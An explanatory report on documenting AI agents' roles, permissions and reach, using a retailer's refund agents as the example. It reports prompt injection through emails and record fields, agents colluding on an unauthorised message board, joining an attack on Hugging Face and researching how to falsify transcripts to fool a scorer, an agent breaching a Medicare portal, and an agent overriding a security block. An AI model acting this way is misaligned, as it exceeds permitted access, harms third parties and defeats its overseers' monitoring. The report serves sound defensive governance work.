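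Permissions are clearest when written as an action on a particular thing, such as "read customer records" instead of "database access". Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, also want each card to include evidence of least privilege, the rule that an agent gets only the permissions its task needs. The retailer could meet this by adding a line to each permission that names the task requiring it. The card should also state how the system enforces each limit. IMDA prefers using access controls to make a tool unavailable over telling the agent in a prompt not to use it. If the 500-euro limit were only a sentence in Payments' instructions, a cleverly worded email might get the agent to ignore it.

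Instruction links should appear on the cards of both agents. If Planner's card lists Payments but Payments' card omits Planner, one of the cards is wrong, and the retailer can spot the mismatch by reading the roster. Links to other companies' agents need particular care. One practitioner interviewed by Elsayed and Jones worried that a third party's agent might have access to a fourth or fifth party without authorisation. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's cases, by default confines agents that come with bought software to that software.

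IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. A person may approve every action, work alongside the agent and approve significant steps, approve only critical steps, or just observe. Choosing a level for each kind of action is often better than choosing one for the whole agent. Dayos, an automation company, lets its IT support agent handle password resets and similar requests without an engineer, which covers 60% of tickets. For another 30%, such as failed connections between programs, the agent proposes a repair and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not touch the last 10%, which include security changes. The card also needs a rule for when the approver is away, and IMDA recommends refusing the action by default.

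One practitioner asked Elsayed and Jones, "Where's the kill switch in the chain?" The card should describe how the kill switch works, list who may use it and include a plan for unfinished work. If a manager disables Payments at the wrong moment, a customer may have the money while the ledger still shows the claim as unpaid.

The system or its surroundings may change before the review date, so a date alone is not enough. IMDA lists technical, environmental, performance and regulatory triggers for a review. Opening the Polish shop would be an environmental trigger, even if the software had not changed. A retired agent may still have a working login, which the operator has to cancel. The operator should keep the old card, since an auditor may ask about a refund from the previous year.

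### How existing formats compare

Elsayed and Jones based their agent card on a survey of 370 executives and interviews with ten AI governance practitioners and experts. Almost all the interviewees wanted an inventory of agents first. "You have to start with a catalog, because the rest is very complex," one said. In the survey, 80.2% rated safeguards that automatically block policy violations as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% said the same of audit trails. The paper reports 40% for human oversight of high-impact decisions, but that figure includes only "highly critical" ratings, so it does not show that executives cared less about oversight.

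Elsayed and Jones did not test whether agent cards prevent harm, so their study is better evidence of what the participants want than of what works. They also do not explain how they recruited the participants. Both work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and they recommend that governance platforms generate agent cards automatically. Software can copy versions and permissions from the running system more reliably than a clerk can, but a person still has to decide why Payments needs a permission and who will be responsible for its use.

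Mavračić's Policy Card is stricter. It must name an owner, though this may be the card's owner rather than the agent's. Its rules allow an action, deny it or refer it to a person. In his example of a bank's payments agent, one rule allows low-risk payments of up to 2,000 to familiar payees. A second refers first payments of 1,000 or more, and any payment with a location mismatch, to a person. A third blocks payments to sanctioned parties. The paper prints only some of the card's rules, but these three show how hard it is to write a complete set. None covers a low-risk payment of 3,000 to a familiar payee, and a payment of 500 with a location mismatch can fall under both the first rule and the second. Such rules should include a default, preferably refusal, and an order of precedence.

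Vault is HashiCorp's software for controlling access to passwords and other secrets. According to HashiCorp's *Agent registry*, every agent's record must have a display name and correspond to one identity in Vault, but the owner and description are optional. An operator could therefore register an agent without recording who is responsible for it or what it is for. An operator that uses Vault should require both fields in its own approval procedure. The registry is stronger on enforcement, since by default an agent acting on a person's behalf can read its own record but cannot use that person's permissions to loosen its own limits.

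The Agent2Agent protocol lets agents communicate, including across companies, and its card describes an agent to other agents and their users. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists name, description, version and skills among the card's required fields, while the field for the organisation that provides the agent is optional. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* describes a trimmed version that omits the provider. Neither version has a field for an accountable person or for the agent's permissions. This is partly deliberate, because under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* agents can work together without sharing their plans or how their tools work. That is reasonable between companies with secrets to protect, but it makes the card a poor substitute for a roster. The skills listed on the card are things the agent is likely to do well, which may differ from what it is allowed to do. The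 full card can carry a digital signature, which helps a reader detect tampering but does not prove that the description is true.

| Field | Agentic AI Card (Elsayed and Jones's list) | Policy Card | Vault registry | Agent2Agent card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Not listed | Required, for the card | None | Required |
| Role | Expected behaviours | Scope and rules | Optional description | Description and skills |
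| Owner | Yes | Required | Optional | Optional organisation, no person |
| Model | Not listed | By reference | None | None |
| Permissions | Abilities and evidence of least privilege | Allow, deny or escalate | Upper limit for requests on someone's behalf | None |
| Links to other agents | Interacting entities | No separate field | None | None |
| Autonomy and approvals | Autonomy level | Escalation rules | None | None |
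| Stopping | Not listed | Backout plan | None | None |
| Review | Not listed | Review and expiry dates | Date of last update | None |

The retailer will probably have to keep its own roster and fill parts of it from these sources. IMDA does not prescribe a format either, but it asks for a central catalogue of identities and permissions, and a clear record whenever a person delegates authority to an agent. It also recommends that this authority be narrow, limited to a period or session, and generally non-transferable.

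### When an agent inherits a person's permissions

A list of an agent's own permissions can mislead if the agent also has a person's access. Elsayed and Jones report that agents in companies usually run in the "user context" of their creators, which gives them the same access as their creators. In an example described by a governance professional in health care, an employee who is allowed to see protected health information creates an agent and shares it with a colleague who is not. The colleague can then get the information by asking the agent, even though the colleague's own permissions have not changed. An attacker who takes over such an agent also gets the creator's access.

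IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have. The rule is sensible, but it would not prevent the leak, because the agent has no more access than its creator. The leak happens because the system checks the creator's permissions when someone else is making the request.

HashiCorp's authorisation ceiling can help. When an agent acts on behalf of a person, Vault allows a request only if both the person's permissions and the agent's ceiling allow it. Vault therefore refuses a request for health information when the agent acts for the colleague, who lacks access to it, but may allow the request when the agent acts for its creator, who has access. The ceiling does not apply when the agent acts on its own account, so the roster should record whether an agent uses its own permissions, its creator's or those of the person who is asking.

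An operator can test for this kind of leak. Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, tested the internal agents of City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company. According to IMDA, Knovel logged in through accounts with restricted access, asked indirect questions about forbidden subjects, and compared the answers with those given to authorised users.

### Calculating an agent's reach

The colleague in the health-care example never held the permission and used it by giving an agent instructions. Agents can do the same to one another, so a roster should include each agent's reach as well as its own permissions. If P(a) is the set of permissions that agent a holds, its reach is

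R(a) = P(a) ∪ P(b₁) ∪ P(b₂) ∪ … ∪ P(bₙ),

where b₁ to bₙ are all the agents that a can instruct, directly or in a chain. To calculate it, start with one agent and follow the instruction links, listing each agent you come to. Skip any agent already on the list, since agents that can instruct each other would otherwise keep you going in circles. Then combine the permissions of all the listed agents and count each permission once.

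Intake links directly only to Planner. Planner links to Records and Payments, and Payments links to Reconciler. Intake's own permission is to read mail, but the agents it can reach through these links can read customer records, issue refunds, and read and write to the ledger.

| Agent | Can instruct directly | Own permissions | Size of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Planner | Read mail | 5 |
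| Planner | Records, Payments | None | 4 |
| Records | None | Read customer records | 1 |
| Payments | Reconciler | Issue refunds | 3 |
| Reconciler | None | Read ledger, write ledger | 2 |

Intake holds one permission but can reach five with the help of other agents. It is also the agent that anyone can email, so a fraudster who hides instructions in a complaint starts at the agent with the greatest reach. Planner would look harmless in a plain list of permissions because it holds none, but it can reach four.

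The software firm can reduce reach without removing any permissions. If Reconciler worked through the day's refunds on a nightly schedule and took no instructions from Payments, the reach of Payments would fall from three to one, Planner's from four to two and Intake's from five to three. Adding a link increases reach. If the firm let Records instruct Payments, perhaps to speed up refunds for regular customers, the reach of Records would rise from one to four. In what IMDA calls a swarm, agents work at the same time and hand tasks to one another. If every agent could instruct every other, each of the five would reach all five permissions.

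An auditor can also work backwards from a permission. Three agents (Intake, Planner and Payments) can cause a refund, so an auditor investigating a wrong refund should check all three. Elsayed and Jones's interviewees wanted dependency graphs for a similar purpose. One asked to see an application's direct abilities, then its second- and third-degree connections.

Reach is an upper limit on what an agent can bring about through instructions, because another agent may refuse a request. For example, Planner might reject a suspicious claim from Intake. The retailer should not lower the figure because it expects a refusal, since an attacker may find wording that the other agent accepts. It can lower the figure if a fixed control makes the request impossible. The card should name the permissions as well as count them, because reading mail and sending money each count as one. If the roster omits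 a link or permission, the calculated reach will be too small.

Agents can also influence each other without giving instructions. Records cannot instruct Planner, but Planner reads the customer records that Records sends back. If a customer has typed "refund already approved" into the address field, Planner might treat this as true, and Records will have contributed to a refund that it cannot issue itself. IMDA recommends taint tracing, in which security staff map how untrusted data can move through the system. The retailer needs this map as well as the map of instructions. IMDA also suggests that agents exchange structured requests instead of free text, which leaves less room for stray instructions.

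### Agents that other agents create

Some agents create others for a single task and discard them within minutes. Planner might do this after Christmas, creating a temporary agent to examine the photographs in each claim. Nobody can write cards by hand for thousands of such agents, and IMDA notes that current identity systems have difficulty with agents that create sub-agents. The roster can instead have one card for the template, the fixed design from which Planner creates them. The trace still needs to include each temporary agent's own identifier, along with the identifiers of its template and its parent, the agent that created it.

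For the photograph checker, the card could read: "Template: photo-checker 1.0. Parent: Planner. At most 20 at a time. Each may read the photographs in one claim, but may not instruct or create other agents. Each ends when it reports to Planner, or after five minutes." In the calculation of reach, the template counts as one more agent that Planner can instruct. It adds a permission to read photographs, so Planner would reach five permissions and Intake six.

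Limiting the number of temporary agents matters because many small permissions can add up to a large one. If 20 temporary agents could each issue a refund of 500 euros, together they could pay out 10,000 euros at once. The operator should therefore set a limit for the whole group as well as for each agent. The number of agents can also grow quickly if temporary agents may create more. If Planner created five agents, each of those created five, and each of those created five more, there would be 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 temporary agents.

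The template should fix the permissions instead of copying them from the parent or from the person who started the task. Otherwise, the health-care problem will recur in agents that exist too briefly for anyone to inspect. If Planner can choose the permissions each time, its reach includes every permission it could choose. The lifetime should apply to the agent's login as well as its task. The platform should enforce this limit, because an agent stuck in a loop may never report that it has finished. The parent's card should also state whether stopping the parent stops the agents it has created. If stopping the parent doesn't stop them, a manager who disables Planner could leave 20 photograph checkers running.

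## How undocumented roles lead to harm

An undocumented role is one that an agent fills in the running system but that the roster omits or describes wrongly. Because an agent's reach is calculated from the roster, an undocumented role can make that calculation wrong. Some roles are undocumented from the first day and others become so later, and the two cases need different remedies.

### Four ways a role goes undocumented

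The simplest case is an agent that nobody listed. Employees can build agents inside the project trackers and customer databases they already use without telling whoever keeps the roster. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* describes an online survey of 418 IT and security professionals that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, ran in January 2026. Among respondents, 41% had found unknown agents more than once, although 68% were confident they could monitor their agents.

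A listed agent's card can also go out of date. Suppose a developer lets Records correct customers' addresses as well as read them, and nobody updates the card. The card was accurate when the owner approved it, but it now omits a permission to change data. 1Password, which sells password software, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large American firms about their agents. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026), about 40% of the organisations had agents that could access data nobody had approved them to use. Overall, the agents accessed about twice as much data as had been approved.

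In the third case, the agent's owner has left. The card may still describe the permissions correctly, but nobody reviews the agent or retires it. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports that Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days and 44% had not run for 180 days, yet they kept their access. Arrakis's chief executive blames a lack of owners. But the figures measure inactivity, and some agents run only once a quarter. A quarterly schedule is less likely to explain why an agent has been idle for half a year. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 21% of organisations had a formal process for retiring agents.

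Finally, agents may take up roles among themselves during a run, as when one starts handing out tasks and others carry them out. No design document could have listed these roles because nobody designed them. A mild form of this may be common. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports that 77% of respondents in a survey of more than 380 professionals by the security company Salt said their agents chain actions in sequences no single team designed. The operator can correct the other three cases by updating the roster. For roles that emerge during a run, the roster can only set limits in advance, such as which agents may instruct which others and over what channel, and someone has to watch for agents that exceed those limits.

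### Permissions that drop out of the count

Suppose neither the retailer's roster nor the card for Payments mentions Reconciler. The chain of instructions then appears to end at Payments, and anyone who calculates Intake's reach from the roster will count three permissions: reading mail, reading customer records and issuing refunds. But Payments can still instruct Reconciler, so Intake's actual reach is five permissions.

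| Agent | Reach according to the roster | Actual reach | Permissions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | 3 | 5 | Read ledger, write ledger |
| Planner | 2 | 4 | Read ledger, write ledger |
| Records | 1 | 1 | None |
| Payments | 1 | 3 | Read ledger, write ledger |
| Reconciler | Not listed | 2 | Read ledger, write ledger |

One missing card has made the figures for three other agents wrong, and the retailer uses those figures to decide which safeguards it needs. Its managers know that a fraudster could hide instructions in an email to Intake and perhaps obtain a refund of up to 500 euros, but they accept the risk because the finance manager checks the ledger every Friday and would notice an unexplained refund. However, the same email could lead Planner to instruct Payments, which could instruct Reconciler to record the refund as a supplier's invoice. The retailer would then be relying on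 a ledger that the fraudster can alter. If the managers had seen Reconciler on the roster, they could have asked the finance manager to check the bank statements instead.

### Instructions from an agent with unknown authority

Staff and agents need to know which messages from agents to act on. Suppose a refunds clerk gets a message from Reconciler: "Refund 118 failed. Please pay it by hand." The clerk can't find Reconciler on the roster, but the message came through the company's own system and has the right refund number, so the clerk pays. The first payment had gone through, and the customer now has the money twice. The clerk would have had a reason to refuse if a card had stated that Reconciler reports mismatches to the finance manager and may not request payments.

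The opposite mistake is to ignore an agent whose objection should have been final. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations. The 488 scenarios included contract negotiations, legal work and software releases. In one release task, a security agent responded to a malicious package with the message "BLOCK", but the agent acting as release engineer shipped the code anyway. Documenting the security agent's authority might not have helped, because its message could not stop the release. The release tool would have had to require that agent's approval before continuing.

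Agents also dropped, narrowed or widened limits when they delegated work. Shekkizhar and colleagues saw this happen with price ceilings, caps on renewals and requirements for approval. In the refund system, Planner might tell Payments to "refund the customer" and leave out "for the damaged shoe only". Payments would then act on an instruction the retailer never gave.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes how an error gains authority each time an agent relays it. For example, a customer might falsely claim in an email that a manager has approved the refund. If Intake summarises this claim as "manager approved" and Planner passes that on, Payments receives what looks like the retailer's decision.

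### Checks that nobody makes

Undocumented roles include jobs that everyone believes someone else is doing. Suppose the engineer who wrote Planner's instructions expected Payments to reject duplicate claims, while the engineer responsible for Payments expected Planner to do it. If a customer sends the same claim twice, Planner approves both copies and Payments pays both, even though each agent has followed its instructions. The retailer could have found the gap before any claims arrived by checking whether any card contained the words "rejects duplicate claims".

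Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, measured how often checks fail. They collected 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, which are software kits for building multi-agent systems, and sorted the failures into 14 types. Human annotators agreed closely on the labels, with a score of 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A language model then labelled traces automatically, and its agreement with the humans was 0.77. Missing or incomplete checks made up 8.2% of the failures and incorrect checks another 9.1%. Agents that disobeyed their role specification accounted for only 1.5%. (Earlier versions of the paper give different shares.)

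The 1.5% covers only agents that broke a written role. It leaves out failures that occur because nobody wrote a role, so it does not show that roles hardly matter. In the duplicate-refund example, an annotator would probably record a missing check rather than a broken role. Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair one of the systems, ChatDev, and reported that success rose 9.4% with clearer role specifications and 15.6% with an added check against the overall goal. These results support giving agents clear roles. They give weaker support to a roster, since the researchers changed the agents' instructions and not the documents that operators and auditors read.

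Later work has tested the list of failure types more than the percentages. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares the list with 65 types drawn from research papers and from problems that developers reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code. All 14 of Cemri's types had a match among the 65, but 63% of the GitHub failures belonged to types with no match among the 14. In a closer reading of 50 failures, 78% had no match, but the two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50, so the exact share is uncertain. Cemri's percentages therefore describe only failures that fit the 14 types, and these may be a minority of the failures developers meet. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) presents percentages for its own traces that are identical to Cemri's, so readers should not count them as a second measurement.

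Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, though some agents repeated calculations. Claims were checked only where the procedure forced it, for example by automatically comparing two results and rejecting a mismatch. The retailer should therefore assign each check to a particular agent or person and, where possible, set the payment service not to act until that check is complete.

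The same runs suggest that a roster would not make agents cooperate. Many agents had a directory of the others but contacted nobody unless the task description specified who held a missing document. Some reported that a file had not been provided when an agent in the directory had it. Shekkizhar and colleagues relied largely on automated labelling, which may have missed failures. They make claims about which failures occur but not how often. Their agents also served separate parties, some with opposing interests, whereas the retailer's five agents all work for the same company.

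### Actions without an author and agents without a switch

Suppose the finance manager finds a false ledger entry. The trace shows the login of an accounts clerk who set up Reconciler under her own name a year ago. She denies making the entry, and the trace can't prove whether she did. Nudge Security, which tracks AI tools in its customers' systems, warns that when an agent uses its creator's access, "your logs show the employee, not the agent" (*AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, Help Net Security, 2026). The agent may also keep its access after the employee changes jobs.

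To find a responsible person, an investigator has to trace the login to the agent and then the agent to its owner, and either step can fail. *Who owns AI agent access?* (Help Net Security, 2026) summarises another survey of January 2026, in which the Cloud Security Alliance asked 228 IT and security professionals about both steps. In 43% of organisations, agents used shared or generic accounts, and 31% let agents use a person's identity. When an agent did something unintended, 15% were unsure who was responsible. One network administrator in the 1Password survey described a major outage after an agent used an expired credential. Finding the cause took a long time because the company had almost no audit trail for non-human accounts.

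In an emergency, operators may fail to stop an agent that is missing from the roster. For example, a shift manager who suspects fraud might disable Intake, Planner, Records and Payments, the only agents listed. Reconciler, which is unlisted, would keep running and might mark refunds as paid that Payments never sent. An auditor who chooses agents to inspect from the roster might also miss Reconciler, because even a larger sample could not include it.

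Even the agents a company knows about can be hard to stop. In Salt's survey, only 17.5% of respondents could automatically halt an agent that behaved unexpectedly, and only 12.5% could consistently trace an agent's complete path from instruction to outcome. An agent that looks inactive may also still be on. Arrakis found that outsiders could start about a quarter of the dormant agents by sending a request without proving who they were.

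Most of these figures come from companies with security products to sell, and many record what staff believe about their systems. They are good evidence that missing owners, shared logins and unknown agents are widespread, but they do not establish how much harm results. For example, nearly two-thirds of the organisations in the larger Cloud Security Alliance survey reported an incident involving agents in the previous year, but the published summary does not separate incidents with unlisted agents from the rest.

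### Roles that agents gave one another

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the division of labour that developed there.

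One agent, which METR calls PHASEONE[big] because part of its name is confidential, joined about ten hours after the board began. It became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board during its active periods. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. METR sampled 30 runs at random and found that 9 had received work originating with PHASEONE[big]. The sample is small, so the true share could be from about 17% to 48%.

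The coordinator also turned some long-running agents into "recruiters", which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that could ruin their own chances in the test but give the others useful information. To manage shared tools, the agents adopted terms such as "owner", "HOLD" and "VETO". OpenAI had assigned none of these roles, and the coordinator had authority only because other agents did what it asked.

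A roster made at launch could have listed every agent the same way: "Solves its own task; gives and takes no instructions." That entry would have been correct in the afternoon and wrong for some agents by the next morning. The calculated reach would also have been wrong, because it would have included no links between agents. Even a corrected figure would have understated the change, since reach counts kinds of permission, not the number of agents working together. METR judged that the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, however long it ran.

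About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% took part. Their written reasoning shows they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but they joined because they thought it would help the others. They would therefore have learned little from clearer role descriptions.

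A record of permitted channels could have made the problem in this incident easier to recognise. If the record bars agents from communicating with each other, any message between them is a reason to investigate, whatever it contains. Someone, or some program, still has to look for such messages and have the power to act on them. The incident does not prove that a roster would have prevented the attack, and METR did not examine that question.

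METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Some messages were missing from their data. OpenAI set the period under review and could remove non-public information from the published text, although METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed apart from the omissions it marks.

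### Late discovery at the Medicare portal

The Medicare case shows how long an agent's unauthorised action can go unnoticed. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The damage appears to have been small. OpenAI told Information Age (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*) that the agent had accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence it had accessed patient records.

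OpenAI notified the Australian government by email on 10 September, 84 days after its agent accessed the portal. The company had discovered the access in mid-August, while reviewing its agents' earlier activity after the Hugging Face attack, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post based on OpenAI's account and press reports. OpenAI therefore took about 58 days to discover the access and another 26 to notify the government. The email went to a public inbox, where staff read it the next day. The agency responsible for the portal reported the matter to Australia's cybersecurity authority on 15 September.

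The two delays call for different remedies. OpenAI could have shortened the first by checking its agents' traces sooner. The Australian side also missed the access, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). OpenAI chose the second delay, saying it wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, though it accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings earlier. An operator can reduce this kind of delay by recording who must notify outsiders about each agent's mistakes, and how soon.

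The longer the error continued, the more entries the retailer would have to correct. If Reconciler mislabelled ten refunds a day, there would be 580 false entries after 58 days and 840 after 84. But the public accounts of the Medicare case do not show that the agent's role was undocumented, or that OpenAI lacked a person responsible for it. They also cannot show that a roster would have prevented the access or led to its discovery.

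### Monitoring roles that must stay confidential

Some operators will object that a complete roster would reveal their defences. The retailer might run a sixth agent, Watcher, that reads the traces for signs of fraud and can freeze a payment. A dishonest employee who found Watcher on the roster could try to avoid the signs it looks for, and monitored agents might do the same. In the Hugging Face incident, METR found agents researching how to falsify their transcripts because they wrongly believed an automated scorer would read them.

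The objection is a good reason to restrict who can read Watcher's card, but not to go without one. The auditor and the accountable person at the retailer need to know that Watcher exists, who owns it, what it can read, and that it can freeze payments. They do not always need the exact patterns that trigger an alarm, and other employees may need none of this. If the retailer suspects the person who would normally own the card, a director outside that person's department can hold it.

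The general roster can include a numbered entry marked "restricted" and name the post that holds the full card. An auditor can then count the agents and ask for the missing details. If even the existence of a monitor is sensitive, the retailer can list it separately and give both lists to the auditor. In a comparable arrangement between OpenAI and METR, the investigators read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, while the public received a report with some details removed.

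A message from a secret monitor looks much like one from an impostor. If Watcher told the refunds clerk to stop a payment, the clerk could not check its authority. The retailer can avoid this by having Watcher freeze the payment through the payment service, which can verify its login, and by giving the clerk the name of a manager to call about any frozen refund. That manager needs access to the restricted card.

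## Checking the record against the running system

The retailer can find undocumented roles by comparing its full roster, including restricted entries, with what is actually running. The checker, preferably someone who did not build the agents, lists the agents found in several independent sources and matches them to the roster. The checker then compares the permissions on each card with those the agent holds and uses, settles every difference, and signs and dates the result. According to *Can Your AI Survive An Audit?* (2026), an article by the law firm ENSafrica, many organisations will struggle just to identify all the AI they use, partly because ordinary business software now includes it.

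### Collecting agents from independent sources

Every source of evidence misses some agents, so the retailer needs several.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logins and keys issued | Agents with their own login | Agents that use a person's login |
| Network and model-service traffic | Programs that contact a model | Models that run on a laptop; laptops outside the company network |
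| Exports from agent platforms | Agents built there, with their settings | Agents built anywhere else |
| Bills | Paid use of models, by account | Free services; separate agents on one account |
| Interviews | What an agent is for and who wanted it | Agents that people have forgotten or would rather not mention |

In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) studied how to find agents that employees run on Windows laptops without approval. Network logs can show that a laptop contacted a model service, but not which program did so. A software inventory lists installed products, so it can miss an agent that is just a script of a few dozen lines and needs no installation. On one computer, a commercial programming agent left all six kinds of evidence the researchers looked for, including installation records, settings and history. A home-made agent left only two: its connection to the model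 service and the commands it ran.

Suspicious behaviour alone doesn't identify an AI agent, because ordinary software also connects to the internet and runs commands. Canale and Soulis wrote three scripts that behaved just like their test agents but contacted non-AI services. A rule based only on behaviour flagged all three. Their own detector, which also checks what service a program contacts, flagged none of them and, with ordinary user rights, found all 12 test agents in most runs. It missed an agent that had finished before the scan, one inside a Linux system running on the same laptop, and one that reached its model through an unlisted relay. Because the researchers tested their own detector on a single laptop and corrected it after seeing some of the results, the study is a better guide to which agents are hard to find than to how many a company would find.

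A scan can miss an agent that connects only briefly. When an agent did so every ten seconds, about one scan in three detected it. Scans at regular intervals can repeatedly fall between its connections. They detected this agent in three of five runs in one set of tests and in none of five in another. Scanning at random times avoids this problem. If each scan has an independent one-in-three chance of detecting the agent, ten scans made while it is running have a 1 − (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 98% chance of detecting it at least once.

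An official registry also needs checking. HashiCorp's Vault treats a login without an agent record as an ordinary client and does not apply the rules for agents to it. An export of the agent registry would therefore omit any agent that someone set up as an ordinary client. The retailer should export all logins and ask each login's owner what uses it.

A company can't learn from published surveys how many agents it has missed. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's estimate that companies see roughly a third of the AI they use. The vendor studied customers of its own discovery product, who may have bought it because they suspected a problem.

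### Matching agents and comparing permissions

The same agent may appear as "payments-01" in the list of logins, "Refund bot" on the platform and a project number on the bill. The retailer should match agents by login or another fixed identifier, because names change and two teams may choose the same one. It should also check each finding before adding it to the roster. Canale and Soulis's detector once reported leftovers of a GitHub programming agent that was not on the computer, because another GitHub product had started using the same folder.

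The checker then compares three lists of permissions for each agent: those its card declares, those the access system grants, and those it used according to the traces. The results for the refund system might look like this:

| Agent | Declared | Granted | Used in September | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Read mail | Read mail | Read mail | No change |
| Planner | None | None | Read customer records, with an engineer's login | Cancel the borrowed access and investigate |
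| Records | Read customer records | Read and change customer records | Read customer records | Remove permission to change |
| Payments | Refunds up to 500 euros | Refunds up to 500 euros | Refunds up to 340 euros | Ask the owner whether a lower limit would do |
| Reconciler | No card | Read and write ledger | Read and write ledger | Find an owner, then write a card or switch it off |

Planner used a permission that nobody had granted it, which usually means an agent is acting through someone else's login. Unused permissions, like the one to change customer records, are candidates for removal, but the owner should first confirm that no seasonal task needs them, since a month of traces will not show work on the annual accounts.

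Editing the card to match the system is the quickest way to settle a difference, but it can turn an accidental permission into an approved one. If a clerk added "change customer records" to Records' card, the next check would find nothing wrong. The owner should decide whether the card or the system is wrong, and write down the reason.

The signed result should state the period it covers, the sources used, any source that was unavailable, and the differences still unsettled. Each unsettled difference should have a named person responsible for it and a deadline. A software timestamp cannot replace this. Vault automatically records when someone last edited an agent's entry, but that person may have changed the description without checking the permissions.

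### Estimating how many agents are missing

The overlap between two sources gives a rough estimate of how many agents both have missed. As an illustration, suppose a company larger than the retailer finds 120 agents in its model-service traffic and 90 in its list of logins, with 72 on both lists. The traffic search found 72 of the 90 agents with logins, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all agents, its 120 agents are 80% of the total, which must be 150. In general,

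estimated total = (found by first method × found by second method) / found by both = 120 × 90 / 72 = 150.

The two lists contain 120 + 90 − 72 = 138 different agents, so about 12 are probably missing from both. Even if the method is sound, random error means the total could be anywhere from roughly 140 to 160.

The calculation assumes that the two methods are independent, meaning that an agent on one list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the second. The assumption fails if both methods miss the same kind of agent. Suppose the company also has 50 home-made agents that run on employees' laptops, use models stored there and have no login of their own. Neither method can detect them, so all three counts stay the same and the formula still gives 150. The true total is 200, and 62 agents are missing instead of 12. The estimate is also too low if both methods find busy agents more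 easily than idle ones.

Poor matching has the opposite effect. If the company failed to recognise 12 of the 72 shared agents because they had different names on the two lists, the overlap would fall to 60 and the estimated total would rise to 180. The estimate would also be too high if the two methods covered different parts of the company, such as its offices and its warehouses, because the overlap would be small. Both lists should cover the same agents over the same period, since agents that start or stop between the two searches also distort the overlap.

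Interviews with randomly chosen teams can test the estimate of 150 agents. The 138 known agents are 92% of that total, so if the teams describe 25 agents, about 23 should already be on the lists. If ten of the 25 are new, the two methods probably miss the same kinds of agents, and the company should find out what those ten have in common.

### What an error-free sample proves

A company with hundreds of agents may be able to check only some of its cards in detail. Suppose, again as an illustration, that it picks 60 at random from a large roster and finds no errors. It can then be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 4.9%. If *p* is the share of cards with an error, the chance of drawing 60 correct ones is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%. On a roster of 1,000 agents, almost 50 cards could still be wrong.

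Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 cards without an error. If one of the 60 cards had been wrong, the limit would have risen to nearly 8%. Someone other than the agents' owners should draw the sample, because owners may offer their best cards. The result also covers only errors the checker could recognise. A checker can easily spot a wrong model version but may miss a false role description that looks plausible.

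It makes more sense to check every agent that can move money or has a large reach, and sample the rest, than to sample all agents at random, which is as likely to skip a payment agent as one that books meeting rooms. A sample drawn from the roster cannot include unlisted agents, so the company needs a second sample from the traces or the list of logins to check whether running agents have cards. The retailer has only five agents (six with Watcher) and should check them all.

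### What makes a record go stale

A card that is correct when written may be wrong a week later. ENSafrica points out that companies replace or adapt models, change the systems that retrieve information for those models, and add data. For agents, the operator also has to track changes to tools, links and owners.

| Change | What becomes unreliable | How the operator can notice |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Test results and the link to the model card | Log the version that the model service reports |
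| Changed instructions | Role and its limits | Compare a fingerprint of the text each night |
| Added tool or permission | Permissions and reach | Compare the card with the access system |
| New link between agents | Reach of every agent that can use the link | Search traces for messages between unlinked agents |
| Departed owner | Who answers for the agent | Compare owners with the personnel department's list of leavers |

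A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one character of an agent's instructions produces a different code. The operator can't use this method on most commercial models because, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), operators can't access the hashes of closed models' weights, the numbers that make up a model. The retailer can ask the software firm to use a fixed model version and announce changes. It can also rerun the same hundred test claims every week. Small variations are normal, but a sudden change in the decisions would be a reason to ask what has changed.

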